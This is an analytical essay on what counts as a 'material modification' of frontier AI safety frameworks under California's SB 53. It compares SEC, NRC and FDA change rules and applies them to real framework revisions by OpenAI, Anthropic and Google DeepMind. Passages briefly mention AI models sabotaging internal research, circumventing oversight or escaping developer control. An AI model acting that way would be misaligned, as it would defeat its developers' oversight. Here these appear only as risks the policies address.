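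Securities lawyers can consult decades of cases, many of them brought by private investors. Only the Attorney General can sue over a framework, so courts will probably take much longer to interpret "material modification". Some securities cases may still help, because they deal with documents that resemble frameworks. In a 2017 decision about Hewlett-Packard, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected a claim that the company's code of ethics had misled shareholders after its chief executive broke it. The court regarded the code as aspirational. It might treat a developer's promise of only "appropriate" safeguards the same way, and deleting that word would then be hard to call material. A threshold that requires the company to install filters before a release is much more than an aspiration.

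### Two rules that sort changes to documents

*TSC* and *Basic* are about facts that a company left out or denied. Two SEC rules deal directly with amended documents, so they are closer to what a framework law needs.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the SEC to require immediate disclosure of "any change" to a company's code of ethics for senior financial officers. The SEC's rule, Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, is narrower. A company must describe an amendment and give its date within four business days, on Form 8-K or on its website, only if the amended provision applies to certain top officers and relates to listed subjects, such as conflicts of interest, accurate disclosure and compliance with the law. It doesn't have to disclose "technical, administrative or other non-substantive amendments". The item also covers waivers, which are decisions not to apply a provision in a particular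 case.

This is a listed-subject test with an exemption for trivial edits, so nobody has to estimate how important an amendment is. If a framework law used this test with SB 53's ten subjects, the spelling correction would be technical and the new team name administrative. The testing schedule and the higher threshold would be substantive, as would the new domain if it falls within the law. The developer could classify these changes in an afternoon by comparing the two texts and confirming that the renamed team had kept its powers.

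The SEC's exemption isn't perfectly clear, because it doesn't define "non-substantive" any more than SB 53 defines "material", but it poses a narrower question. Someone deciding whether an edit is substantive asks only whether it changes what anyone must do. Materiality also depends on how much the change matters, and lawyers will disagree about that much more often. They can still disagree about whether an edit is substantive, because changing "will" to "should" may be a matter of style in one company and end a binding promise in another.

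Item 5.05 requires less explanation than California's law because the company only has to describe the amendment briefly, not justify it. Covering every substantive change therefore takes little work. California could combine the two approaches by requiring a short description of each substantive edit and a full justification only for edits that an informed outsider would consider important.

Rule 485 applies to mutual funds and some similar investment products, which must keep their prospectuses up to date. A fund that wants to make a material change, such as a new investment strategy, files an amendment that normally takes effect after 60 days, or 75 if it adds a new fund. During that time the SEC's staff can review it and ask for changes. An amendment can take effect as soon as the fund files it if it only makes "non-material changes" or serves another listed purpose, such as updating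 financial statements. The fund has to certify that the amendment qualifies.

Under a similar rule, the invented developer could not have raised its biology threshold on 1 March and released a less protected model on 10 March. If it filed the edit on 1 March, the new threshold would take effect on 30 April, and until then version 1.0 would require misuse filters and stronger security. The rule would also settle which text binds the developer before publication, which California's law leaves open.

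Under a rule like Rule 485, a developer that wrongly treats an edit as material loses two months to the longer wait, so developers would have a strong incentive to call their edits non-material. Rule 485 doesn't define "material". It relies on the word's general meaning in securities law and on regular review by the SEC's staff, and California has no equivalent review.

A waiting period could also delay improvements. Adding harmful manipulation to the framework would probably be a material change, so the developer might have to wait two months before the new evaluations became binding. It could run them voluntarily in the meantime, but outsiders couldn't hold it to them. The SEC can let a fund's amendment take effect early if this is consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors. For frameworks, it would be simpler to let changes that only add protection take effect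 at once and make the others wait. Readers may consider both kinds of change equally important, so a reader-based test can't separate them, and someone would have to judge how each change affects safety.

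## Tests based on the effect on safety, from nuclear and drug regulation

If only changes that reduce protection have to wait, someone must judge how each change affects safety. Operators of American nuclear plants have made that judgment for decades, and drug companies make a similar one when they edit the safety plans for risky medicines. The rules in both fields classify changes by their effect on safety, so a change that few readers would notice can still need a regulator's approval.

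### Emergency plans and quality-assurance programs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's nuclear plants. Section 50.54 of its regulations covers changes to two documents that, like safety frameworks, describe how an organization will act rather than how a reactor works.

Every plant has an emergency plan for responding to a release of radiation. Under paragraph (q), the plant's owner can change the plan without approval only if its own analysis shows that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets the NRC's standards. A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the owner less able to perform an "emergency planning function", which the NRC defines as "a capability or resource necessary to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency". Suppose a plant's owner wants to cut the night emergency crew from six people to four.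 If four people can't measure the radiation and alert the county at the same time, the owner needs approval first, even if the rest of the plan stays the same.

The owner must also report every change, with a summary of its analysis, within 30 days after the change takes effect. California's 30-day duty has no such clear starting point. The NRC's marked-up proposal, *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would let owners make every change without approval and keep the paperwork for inspectors.

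Paragraph (a) of the same section covers a plant's quality-assurance program, its system for checking that people design, build and maintain safety equipment correctly. According to the NRC (1999), the owner can change the program without approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the agency previously accepted. Administrative improvements and spelling, punctuation or editorial corrections don't count as reductions.

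The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, petitioned in 1995 to let owners make more kinds of change without approval. In 1999 the NRC listed six kinds that it considered routine, because experience had shown that they did not significantly reduce a program's effectiveness. For example, owners can adopt standards that the NRC has endorsed or replace detailed organization charts with generic ones. They can also reorganize, provided that quality-assurance staff keep the authority they need and, in the NRC's words, "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.

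These exemptions cover the invented developer's first two edits. They explicitly include spelling corrections. Renaming the Frontier Risk Team falls under the exemption for reorganizations because the team's staff, powers and reporting line stay the same. If the edit had also moved the team under the executive responsible for release dates, it would have needed approval, because the team would have lost some of its independence from the release schedule.

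The exemption for punctuation needs care because punctuation can change what a framework requires. A parallel rule on quality assurance for transporting radioactive material exempts only "non-substantive" changes to punctuation, according to FindLaw's copy. If a framework requires "filters, and monitoring where feasible", a developer that deletes the comma could argue that filters, too, are required only where feasible.

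Staff can usually apply the test for quality-assurance programs by comparing the old and new texts. For an emergency plan, they also need to know what the organization can actually do. This makes the test harder to apply but better at detecting promises that the organization no longer has enough people to keep.

### How a plant screens a change under section 50.59

Section 50.59 covers changes to the plant and its procedures. The baseline is the final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the equipment, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it can. According to *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the rule's text in the government's online eCFR, the owner can make a change without approval only if it does not require amending the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the license, and does not meet any of eight criteria.

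Suppose a plant has a valve that closes within five seconds of a pipe break, to stop radioactive steam from escaping. The owner wants to allow eight seconds, because slower closing causes less wear. Under the NRC's guidance, the owner assesses the change in three steps: an applicability determination, a screening and an evaluation.

To see whether the general rule applies, the engineers check whether a more specific rule governs the change, as section 50.54(q) does for emergency plans, and whether the five-second limit is in the technical specifications. In this example, neither is the case.

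In the screening, they decide whether the proposal is a "change" as the rule defines it. A proposal counts as a change if it affects what the equipment must do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will work. Repainting the valve would need no further analysis, but the slower closing time does because the valve is meant to stop the steam quickly.

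The evaluation then applies the eight criteria.

| The owner needs approval if the change would... | Slower valve |
|---|---|
| cause more than a minimal increase in how often an analyzed accident happens | No, because pipes will break no more often |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions | No, because the valve will wear less |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analyzed accident | Possibly, because more steam escapes |
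| cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an equipment malfunction | Possibly, if a backup valve that is also slower has to close instead |
| make possible a different type of accident from those in the report | No |
| make possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report | No, because the valve can still only stick open or shut |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | No, if the fuel and containment stay within their limits |
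| depart from the report's method of evaluation | Only if the engineers calculate the new dose differently |

To find out whether the extra steam matters, the engineers recalculate the radiation dose that people near the plant would receive. In 1999, NRC staff proposed treating an increase as minimal if it was no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline, as a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recounts. If the report gives 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the guideline is 25 rem, the largest minimal increase is:

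0.10 × (25 − 5) = 2 rem

If the slower valve raises the dose to 6 rem, the owner can go ahead, but at 8 rem it needs a license amendment first. The staff also proposed a second limit, the guideline value for each accident in the agency's Standard Review Plan. If that value were 5.5 rem, even the increase to 6 rem would need approval. An owner that makes a change without approval must record why it didn't need approval and report the change to the NRC within 24 months.

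The last criterion in the table keeps engineers from mistaking a change in their calculations for a change in the plant's safety. If they use newer software for the eight-second valve and get 4.8 rem instead of the original 5, the drop comes from the software, and the slower valve hasn't made the plant safer. According to the NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC staff concluded in 1997 that engineers must use the same valid method for the plant before and after the change.

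AI developers can make the same mistake when they replace a capability test. If the old biology test put a model above the threshold and the new one puts it below, the model is no less dangerous than before. The developer should run both tests on the same model and publish both results. Under section 50.59, an owner can adjust a method without approval if the results are conservative or essentially the same. A comment on the NRC's guidance cites a calculation whose results differed by less than 1% between two types of computer.

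### Why the rule allows a minimal increase

Under the older version of section 50.59, owners needed approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which included any increase in the probability or consequences of an analyzed accident. The commission decided in 1998 to allow minimal increases without approval, according to an NRC (1999) staff paper.

Plants had also applied the older criteria inconsistently, which the NRC says is why it adopted the present rule. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, Thompson (1997), then the agency's acting executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to let staff seek public comment on new guidance. He acknowledged that industry practice differed in places from what the staff expected. These records show that trained engineers and their regulator could disagree about which changes needed approval, even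 with a detailed safety report to compare against. AI developers have a much looser baseline, so they would probably disagree more. The records don't show how many unsafe changes plants made without approval.

The advisory committee also disputed how "minimal" was defined. It wrote that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, although staff and industry both accepted it. A numerical threshold can therefore make a rule predictable even if it hasn't been shown to be the right one.

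The NRC's 2026 proposal would let an owner use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways a plant can fail and how likely each one is, to show that a change raises the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions by no more than a minimal amount. The usual measures are how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must have found the model acceptable in an earlier application. Owners could also change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their program for checking such methods. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review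 a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Even with good numbers, the owner would have to preserve safety margins and "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. The newer Part 53 rules for reactors, in CustomsMobile's copy, already require, among other conditions, that a change made without approval not cause "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth".

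That criterion would be useful for AI frameworks because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer filters dangerous requests and has staff review suspicious accounts. If it drops the reviews because the filter has worked well, it may be unable to show any increase in successful misuse, but it has lost the layer that would have caught the filter's failures.

### The FDA's three classes

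The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy" when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. This is an enforceable plan that goes beyond the drug's package insert. It may, for example, require doctors to be certified before prescribing the drug, or patients to have laboratory tests.

The FDA's 2009 draft guidance required companies to get approval before changing a drug's risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) instead sorts changes into three classes by how much they affect either information about the drug's serious risks and safe use or what companies, patients and health workers must do.

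| Class | Effect | Examples | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | None, because the change is editorial | Correcting a typo; updating the company's phone number | The company notifies the FDA, can use the new text once the agency receives it, and lists the change in its annual report |
| Minor modification | Limited | Changing the call center's hours; adding online enrollment without altering who qualifies; reordering risk information | The company files the change with reasons and can use it after 30 days; the FDA decides within 60 days |
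| Major modification | Substantial | Adding or removing an element of the strategy; changing how often patients need laboratory tests | The company files the change with reasons and must wait for approval; the FDA decides within 180 days |

A minor modification isn't final until the FDA approves it, even if the company is already using it. Major modifications also need approval, but the FDA decides within 60 days on those that only copy newly approved safety warnings from the drug's label into the strategy.

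The words "limited" and "substantial" would be nearly as vague as "material" without the examples. A change is minor if a company shifts the due dates of its assessments so that reports on several related drugs arrive together, and major if it alters how often the company submits assessments. A developer moving its evaluations to a six-month schedule could use these examples to classify the change without estimating the risk. New York's new office could use its power to write rules to publish similar examples for frameworks.

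The FDA also checks the company's choice of class. Each submission includes a detailed description and a marked-up copy of the new text, and the FDA recommends adding a history of every earlier change. If the company has chosen the wrong class, the agency tells it in writing within 14 days, so a company that files a major change as minor should hear about the mistake before the 30 days are over. By contrast, a nuclear plant's mistaken judgment under section 50.59 could go unreported for up to two years.

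### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system that is already on the market or in use, such as a tool for screening job applicants. The definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment.

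This definition concerns AI systems, so it doesn't determine whether an edit to a safety framework is material. Its compliance test would also work badly in California, whose act sets few minimum standards for a framework's content. After the invented developer raises its biology threshold, its framework still describes how it approaches thresholds, so it still complies. The edit would therefore not count as substantial, even though it removes protection from a whole class of models.

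The exclusion for planned changes is more useful. The developer could state in version 1.0 that it will evaluate its models monthly whenever training compute quadruples in less than three months. Switching to monthly evaluations would then follow the existing framework, and readers would have known about it from the start. This only works if the framework specifies both the change and the condition for making it. If it were enough to write that the developer "may adjust thresholds as the science develops", the developer could treat almost any later threshold as planned.

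### Should only weakening count?

The nuclear rules require approval only for changes that could reduce safety, apart from some changes to methods and design limits. The FDA treats adding an element to a drug's risk mitigation strategy as a major modification, just like removing one. This is reasonable because a new requirement can keep patients from a drug they need or burden the clinics that provide it. Stricter AI safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions, but the framework laws are meant to prevent catastrophes.

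Only changes that weaken a safety framework should require approval or a waiting period, but public notice should cover changes that strengthen it too. However, it can be hard to tell whether an edit strengthens or weakens a framework.

The invented developer's higher biology threshold clearly weakens the framework, because some models lose their required safeguards and none gains any. The move to a six-month testing schedule is harder to judge, because version 1.0 limits only how much training compute can grow between evaluations, and the new text limits only how much time can pass. Under the new schedule, compute that quadruples every three months would grow sixteenfold between evaluations instead of fourfold, while compute that quadruples once a year would only double.

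The edit should count as a weakening because it removes a guarantee that some models would have needed. The developer can avoid the problem by keeping both triggers, so that it runs its evaluations after a fourfold increase in compute or after six months, whichever comes first. That version only adds protection, so it could take effect immediately.

Adding harmful manipulation as a new domain strengthens the framework's text but could weaken protection in the existing domains. Suppose the Frontier Risk Team has twelve people, six working on biology and six on cyberattack. If the developer adds no staff and splits the team evenly across the three domains, biology and cyberattack will have four people each, a third fewer than before. The change would pass the quality-assurance test because the commitments on biology and cyberattack stay the same. It might fail the emergency-plan test because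 the developer may be less able to carry out those commitments.

Requiring approval for every addition would give developers a reason not to add domains. It would be better to have the developer explain who will do the new work and whether its existing evaluations will stay as frequent and thorough. If the team will drop half of its biology tests to make time, that cut is a weakening and should go through the stricter procedure, even if the framework doesn't mention the tests.

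### Revisions that tighten one part and loosen another

Developers often change several parts of a framework at once. Suppose that in one update the hypothetical developer raises its biology threshold and lowers its cyberattack threshold, so that models with weaker hacking abilities also need safeguards. The developer might describe the new version as stronger overall.

To check that claim, someone would have to subtract the reduction in danger from cyberattacks from the increase in danger from biological weapons. Nobody has a common scale for the two, and the people exposed to one danger may gain little from protection against the other. Section 50.59 avoids this calculation by requiring approval if a change meets any one of its criteria, so a plant's owner can't make up for a more frequent accident by making it less severe.

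The FDA doesn't offset changes against each other either. If a company files minor and major modifications together, the whole submission gets the 180-day deadline. To get a minor change such as new call-center hours reviewed sooner, a company can file it separately.

For frameworks, the fairest approach is to classify each edit separately and delay only those that weaken protection. The lower cyberattack threshold could take effect immediately and the higher biology threshold later. The developer should still publish both changes together, because readers may want to know that it moved effort from one danger to the other.

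Some edits should be assessed together because one replaces the other. If a developer replaces a misuse filter with one that blocks everything the old one did and more, removing the old filter is not a separate loss. But the replacement has to cover the same cases. Suppose the developer instead replaces its filter with monitoring of conversations and suspends the accounts of users who seem to be planning an attack. Monitoring may catch patient attackers whom the filter would have missed, but it can act after the model has answered, which is too late to stop someone who needed only one answer. This swap is a weakening, even if monitoring catches more attackers overall.

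### Comparing commitments without measuring the risk

The main objection to using nuclear rules for AI is that most AI frameworks lack the measured safety margins that nuclear plants have. The owner of the plant with the slow valve could compare a calculated dose with a guideline in the same unit. An AI developer has no agreed unit for the danger from its models and no limit to compare it with. The rough estimate of the cost of the higher biology threshold ranged from about $37,000 to $27 million, which is too wide for anyone to decide whether the increase in risk was minimal.

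This is a good reason not to copy section 50.59 directly. Nuclear engineers often rely on judgment instead of a risk calculation, and the NRC's proposal would let them continue to. But their judgment draws on decades of experience with similar equipment, while frontier developers regularly train models that can do things no earlier model could.

The objection is much weaker against the quality-assurance rule, which compares commitments and doesn't require estimating the chance of an accident. That rule is also the closer model for a safety framework, which is mainly a set of promises about tests, safeguards and decisions.

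The old and new texts can be compared fairly exactly. A revision weakens a framework if, in at least one possible situation, the old text required a test, a safeguard or a halt and the new text does not. For the higher biology threshold, that situation is the release of a model that can help a novice make a known weapon but can't help an expert invent a new one. For the testing schedule, it is a model whose training compute has grown fourfold two months after its last evaluation. Adding harmful manipulation creates no such situation on paper, so the developer also has to explain its staffing. An informed outsider could find the first two situations by reading both versions, without access to the company's models.

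This test would also catch some trivial changes. Giving staff six days instead of five to write up test results would count, because the new text requires less on the fifth day. The NRC had the same problem and listed routine changes that don't count. Developers or regulators could write a similar list, which might exempt a change to an internal deadline if it delays no evaluation, safeguard or release decision. Such a list is easier to apply than a threshold set as a percentage of risk, because nobody can measure the risk.

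Vague commitments are a harder problem because they leave little to compare. The NRC has less trouble with them because it accepts a plant's quality-assurance program first and then measures changes against that version. In California, no authority approves a developer's first framework. A rule requiring approval for every reduced commitment would therefore hardly affect a developer that promised little at the start, while a more careful rival would need approval to relax any of its detailed promises. Such a rule, or a long wait before each reduction, would give developers a reason to make fewer commitments unless lawmakers also set a minimum standard for what a framework must promise.

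## Six real revisions put to the tests

Most of the invented developer's edits were easy to classify because each changed only one thing. Real revisions often change several things at once, and the developer's own summary may play down the most important change. The three tests agree on only some of the six revisions below, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made or announced between April 2025 and August 2026.

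For the reader-based test, the reader is an informed outsider who wants to judge how well the developer manages catastrophic risk. For the effect-based test, the question is whether the old and new texts require different tests, safeguards or halts in at least one possible situation, and if so which text requires less. The listed-subject test uses the ten subjects in section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code. In Public.Law's copy, a framework must describe how the developer approaches:

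1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
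6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. securing unreleased model weights against changes or theft by insiders and outsiders
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running internal governance that makes sure these processes happen
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

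Several of these subjects are limited to catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly, so a change about another danger can fall outside the list. Most of the revisions are to voluntary documents, which may not be the frameworks SB 53 regulates, but the classifications treat them as if they were.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a clause on rivals

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 18 December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. The category's highest threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, covered a model whose content had "persuasive effectiveness strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. Version 2, published on 15 April 2025, removed the category. OpenAI said that the framework deals with risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria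 for inclusion".

OpenAI chose to address those risks through other rules. According to Fortune, the company would use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations after release.

The same revision changed the conditions for releasing a dangerous model. Fortune reports that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new text, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reports that the clause on rivals applies only if overall risk does not increase. The new rules also differ less from the old limit than they seem to, because the 2023 framework scored a model's risk after counting its safeguards, so a very capable model with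 good enough filters could have been rated medium.

OpenAI's claim that the revision strengthened its requirements had some basis. The company promised to publish Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and assess how well they work, alongside the capabilities reports it already produced.

thezvi called the argument for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He also reports the verdict of o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which found the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A model's opinion is weak evidence about a safety policy, though it makes for an awkward quotation.

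An informed outsider would consider both changes important, and both weaken the framework. The 2023 framework restricted the release of a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, even if it offered no useful help with biology or hacking, and the 2025 framework no longer does. The clause on rivals lets OpenAI drop a safeguard that it would otherwise have had to keep, provided a condition on overall risk holds. OpenAI could argue that this condition makes the clause harmless, but the company itself decides whether the condition holds.

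The two changes get different results under the listed-subject test. The clause on rivals affects which safeguards apply and how OpenAI decides to deploy a model, which are subjects 3 and 4. Persuasion probably isn't among the ten subjects, because mass persuasion leads only indirectly to the kinds of incident that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. If OpenAI had removed persuasion and changed nothing else, the revision would probably not have counted as material under this test, even though it deleted an entire risk category.

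### Anthropic excludes more insiders from a security standard

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard sets out how the company must protect the weights of models that reach certain capability thresholds. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the standard had to stop. A state-compromised insider is an employee whom a government has recruited or coerced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders", who may be working only for themselves.

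Version 2.2 changed which thieves the security measures needed to stop. The change was in a footnote, and Anthropic called it "a minor revision". The summary at the front of the policy is the same as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), including the promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". A reader who compared only the summaries would have missed the change.

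In the changelog, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that lead to the standard. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as the model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

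The second reason is stronger than the first. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards, so the risk can be large even if few people are able to steal them. Theft is also harder to undo, because Anthropic can't patch a copy that someone else is running, while its plans for ASL-3 included patching new jailbreaks quickly. Still, jailbreaks may be so much more common than theft that they account for most of the danger, and Anthropic can judge this better than outsiders can.

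The footnote matters more because of its timing. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in the same month, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review* (Shapiro, 2026), so the company narrowed the standard just as it began to apply it. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the older version, but the timing calls for an explanation.

The revision is material under the reader-based test, because employees with access are among the people best placed to steal a model. It is also material under the listed-subject test, because subject 7 covers theft by "internal or external parties" and this footnote directly concerns that wording.

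If the effect-based test compares commitments, version 2.2 is weaker, because the standard no longer has to stop a skilled employee who acts alone. If the test measures risk, and we accept Anthropic's reasoning, the effect is too small to count. Anthropic could also argue that the old text never covered such employees and merely failed to exclude them "explicitly", but that doesn't fit the changelog very well. Anthropic explained there why protection against both groups was not warranted, which it would hardly have needed to do if it were only clarifying the old text.

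### Google DeepMind adds risks and rewords thresholds

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, a few months before SB 53 took effect. The revision added harmful manipulation as a risk domain, extended coverage of misalignment and reworded some capability thresholds.

Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework because persuasion did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Persuasion and harmful manipulation aren't identical, but they overlap a great deal, and two leading developers had reached opposite conclusions about whether a framework should cover them. That alone makes Google DeepMind's addition important to an informed outsider, who could use either company's decision to question the other's. Under a test that counted only weakened protection, only OpenAI would have to explain its change.

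Under the listed-subject test, misalignment is on the list because SB 53's catastrophic risks include a model escaping its developer's control, and subject 10 refers to models that circumvent oversight. Harmful manipulation mostly isn't on the list, for the same reason as persuasion. Both additions strengthen the framework on paper, though a new domain can take staff away from existing ones, as in the invented example.

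Reworded thresholds always fall under subject 2, even if the new words mean the same as the old. Under the effect-based test, a reader has to check, for each threshold, whether a model could meet one wording and not the other. Changing "assistance" to "significant assistance" would weaken a threshold, because a model that gave modest but real help would no longer meet it. Changing "assistance" to "help" would not exclude any models. Google DeepMind's version history doesn't help with this comparison because it gives only a date and a link for this revision.

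### Anthropic replaces its promise to pause

Anthropic originally committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

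Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.4 defines as those that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until it matches their overall protection. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" but not necessarily a delay.

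Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model and a rival is a few weeks behind. If Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that the rival is safe, neither commitment to delay applies. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards before going further. The new policy allows it to continue, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

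The new policy also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and some it uses only internally, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

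Anthropic explained the rewrite on the day it took effect. It argued mainly that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen.

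Shapiro summarizes other reasons from the announcement. Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most short biology tests, so it couldn't easily argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies would provide better evidence, but newer models often arrived before the results. Anthropic also cited research by the policy organization RAND, which found that no company can currently reach the highest level of security for model weights without help from national security agencies.

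According to the same summary, Anthropic could have made the old promise easier to keep by redefining the safeguards for more capable models, but thought this would have gone against the policy's intent. Such an edit might have changed only a few sentences and had much the same effect as the rewrite. Replacing the promise openly was better for readers because they could see what had been removed.

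GovAI criticized the self-reporting behind these additions, but the lost promise matters more for materiality because readers can no longer rely on Anthropic to stop under some of the conditions where it had promised to.

The revision is therefore material under all three tests. It would meet the listed-subject test on six separate subjects, because it changed thresholds, safeguards, release decisions, outside review, governance and internal use (subjects 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10). Under the effect-based test, it is a weakening because of the close-rival example, and the new reports don't offset that.

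Anthropic might object that the rewrite makes the world safer, because a unilateral pause would let less careful companies take the lead. This could be true, but a regulator who called the change immaterial for that reason would have to predict how several companies would behave in a race that hasn't happened. Anthropic should make the argument in the published justification, where readers can judge it.

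This was the first of the six revisions to come after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its justification well within 30 days, although the law's duty to do so doesn't normally cover its voluntary policy.

### Anthropic's "minor" clarification of a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect less than six weeks later, on 2 April. On its website, Anthropic described "two minor updates" and wrote that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. But the policy's changelog lists three changes, including the partly substantive one to the threshold for automated AI research. The website's list leaves out the one about how Anthropic uses staff feedback on Risk Reports, which Anthropic may have counted among the "smaller edits for style and clarity" mentioned there.

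The threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was unclear. It could mean that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the first.

The two meanings are further apart than they sound. Anthropic gives an example in version 3.4 in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these produce a ninefold yearly gain in "effective" computing power:

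3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate of progress means getting two years of gains in one year:

9 × 9 = 81

Now suppose that AI tools double researchers' productivity, and that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but not the supply of chips. Algorithms improve ninefold in a year, while computing power still only triples:

9 × 3 = 27

This is three times the normal gain, but only a third of what the threshold requires under the meaning Anthropic chose. A model that produced it would have crossed the threshold under one reading of version 3.0, but would not cross it under version 3.1. In version 3.4, the threshold for automated research determines when a model counts as highly capable, and therefore when the remaining commitments to delay can apply.

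An informed outsider would want to know about this change. It concerns subject 2, so the listed-subject test gives the same answer. The result of the effect-based test depends on what version 3.0 meant. Version 3.1 weakened a commitment if version 3.0 meant productivity, but changed none if it always meant overall progress. Anthropic says the new text better reflects its intent, which it knows better than anyone else, but readers could rely only on the published words.

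The website's other update stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. This really was a clarification, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented the company from pausing, so it wouldn't count as material under the effect-based test. It would count under a crude listed-subject test because it concerns decisions to deploy models. That is a good reason to ask whether an edit alters a commitment on a listed subject, not merely whether it mentions the subject.

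Version 3.1 also came after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic published its reasons with it.

### OpenAI announces a rewrite and changes its practice first

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced new safety rules in response to the attack on Hugging Face and its own concerns about the Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web both called this a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used a milder verb: "we will evolve our Preparedness Framework".

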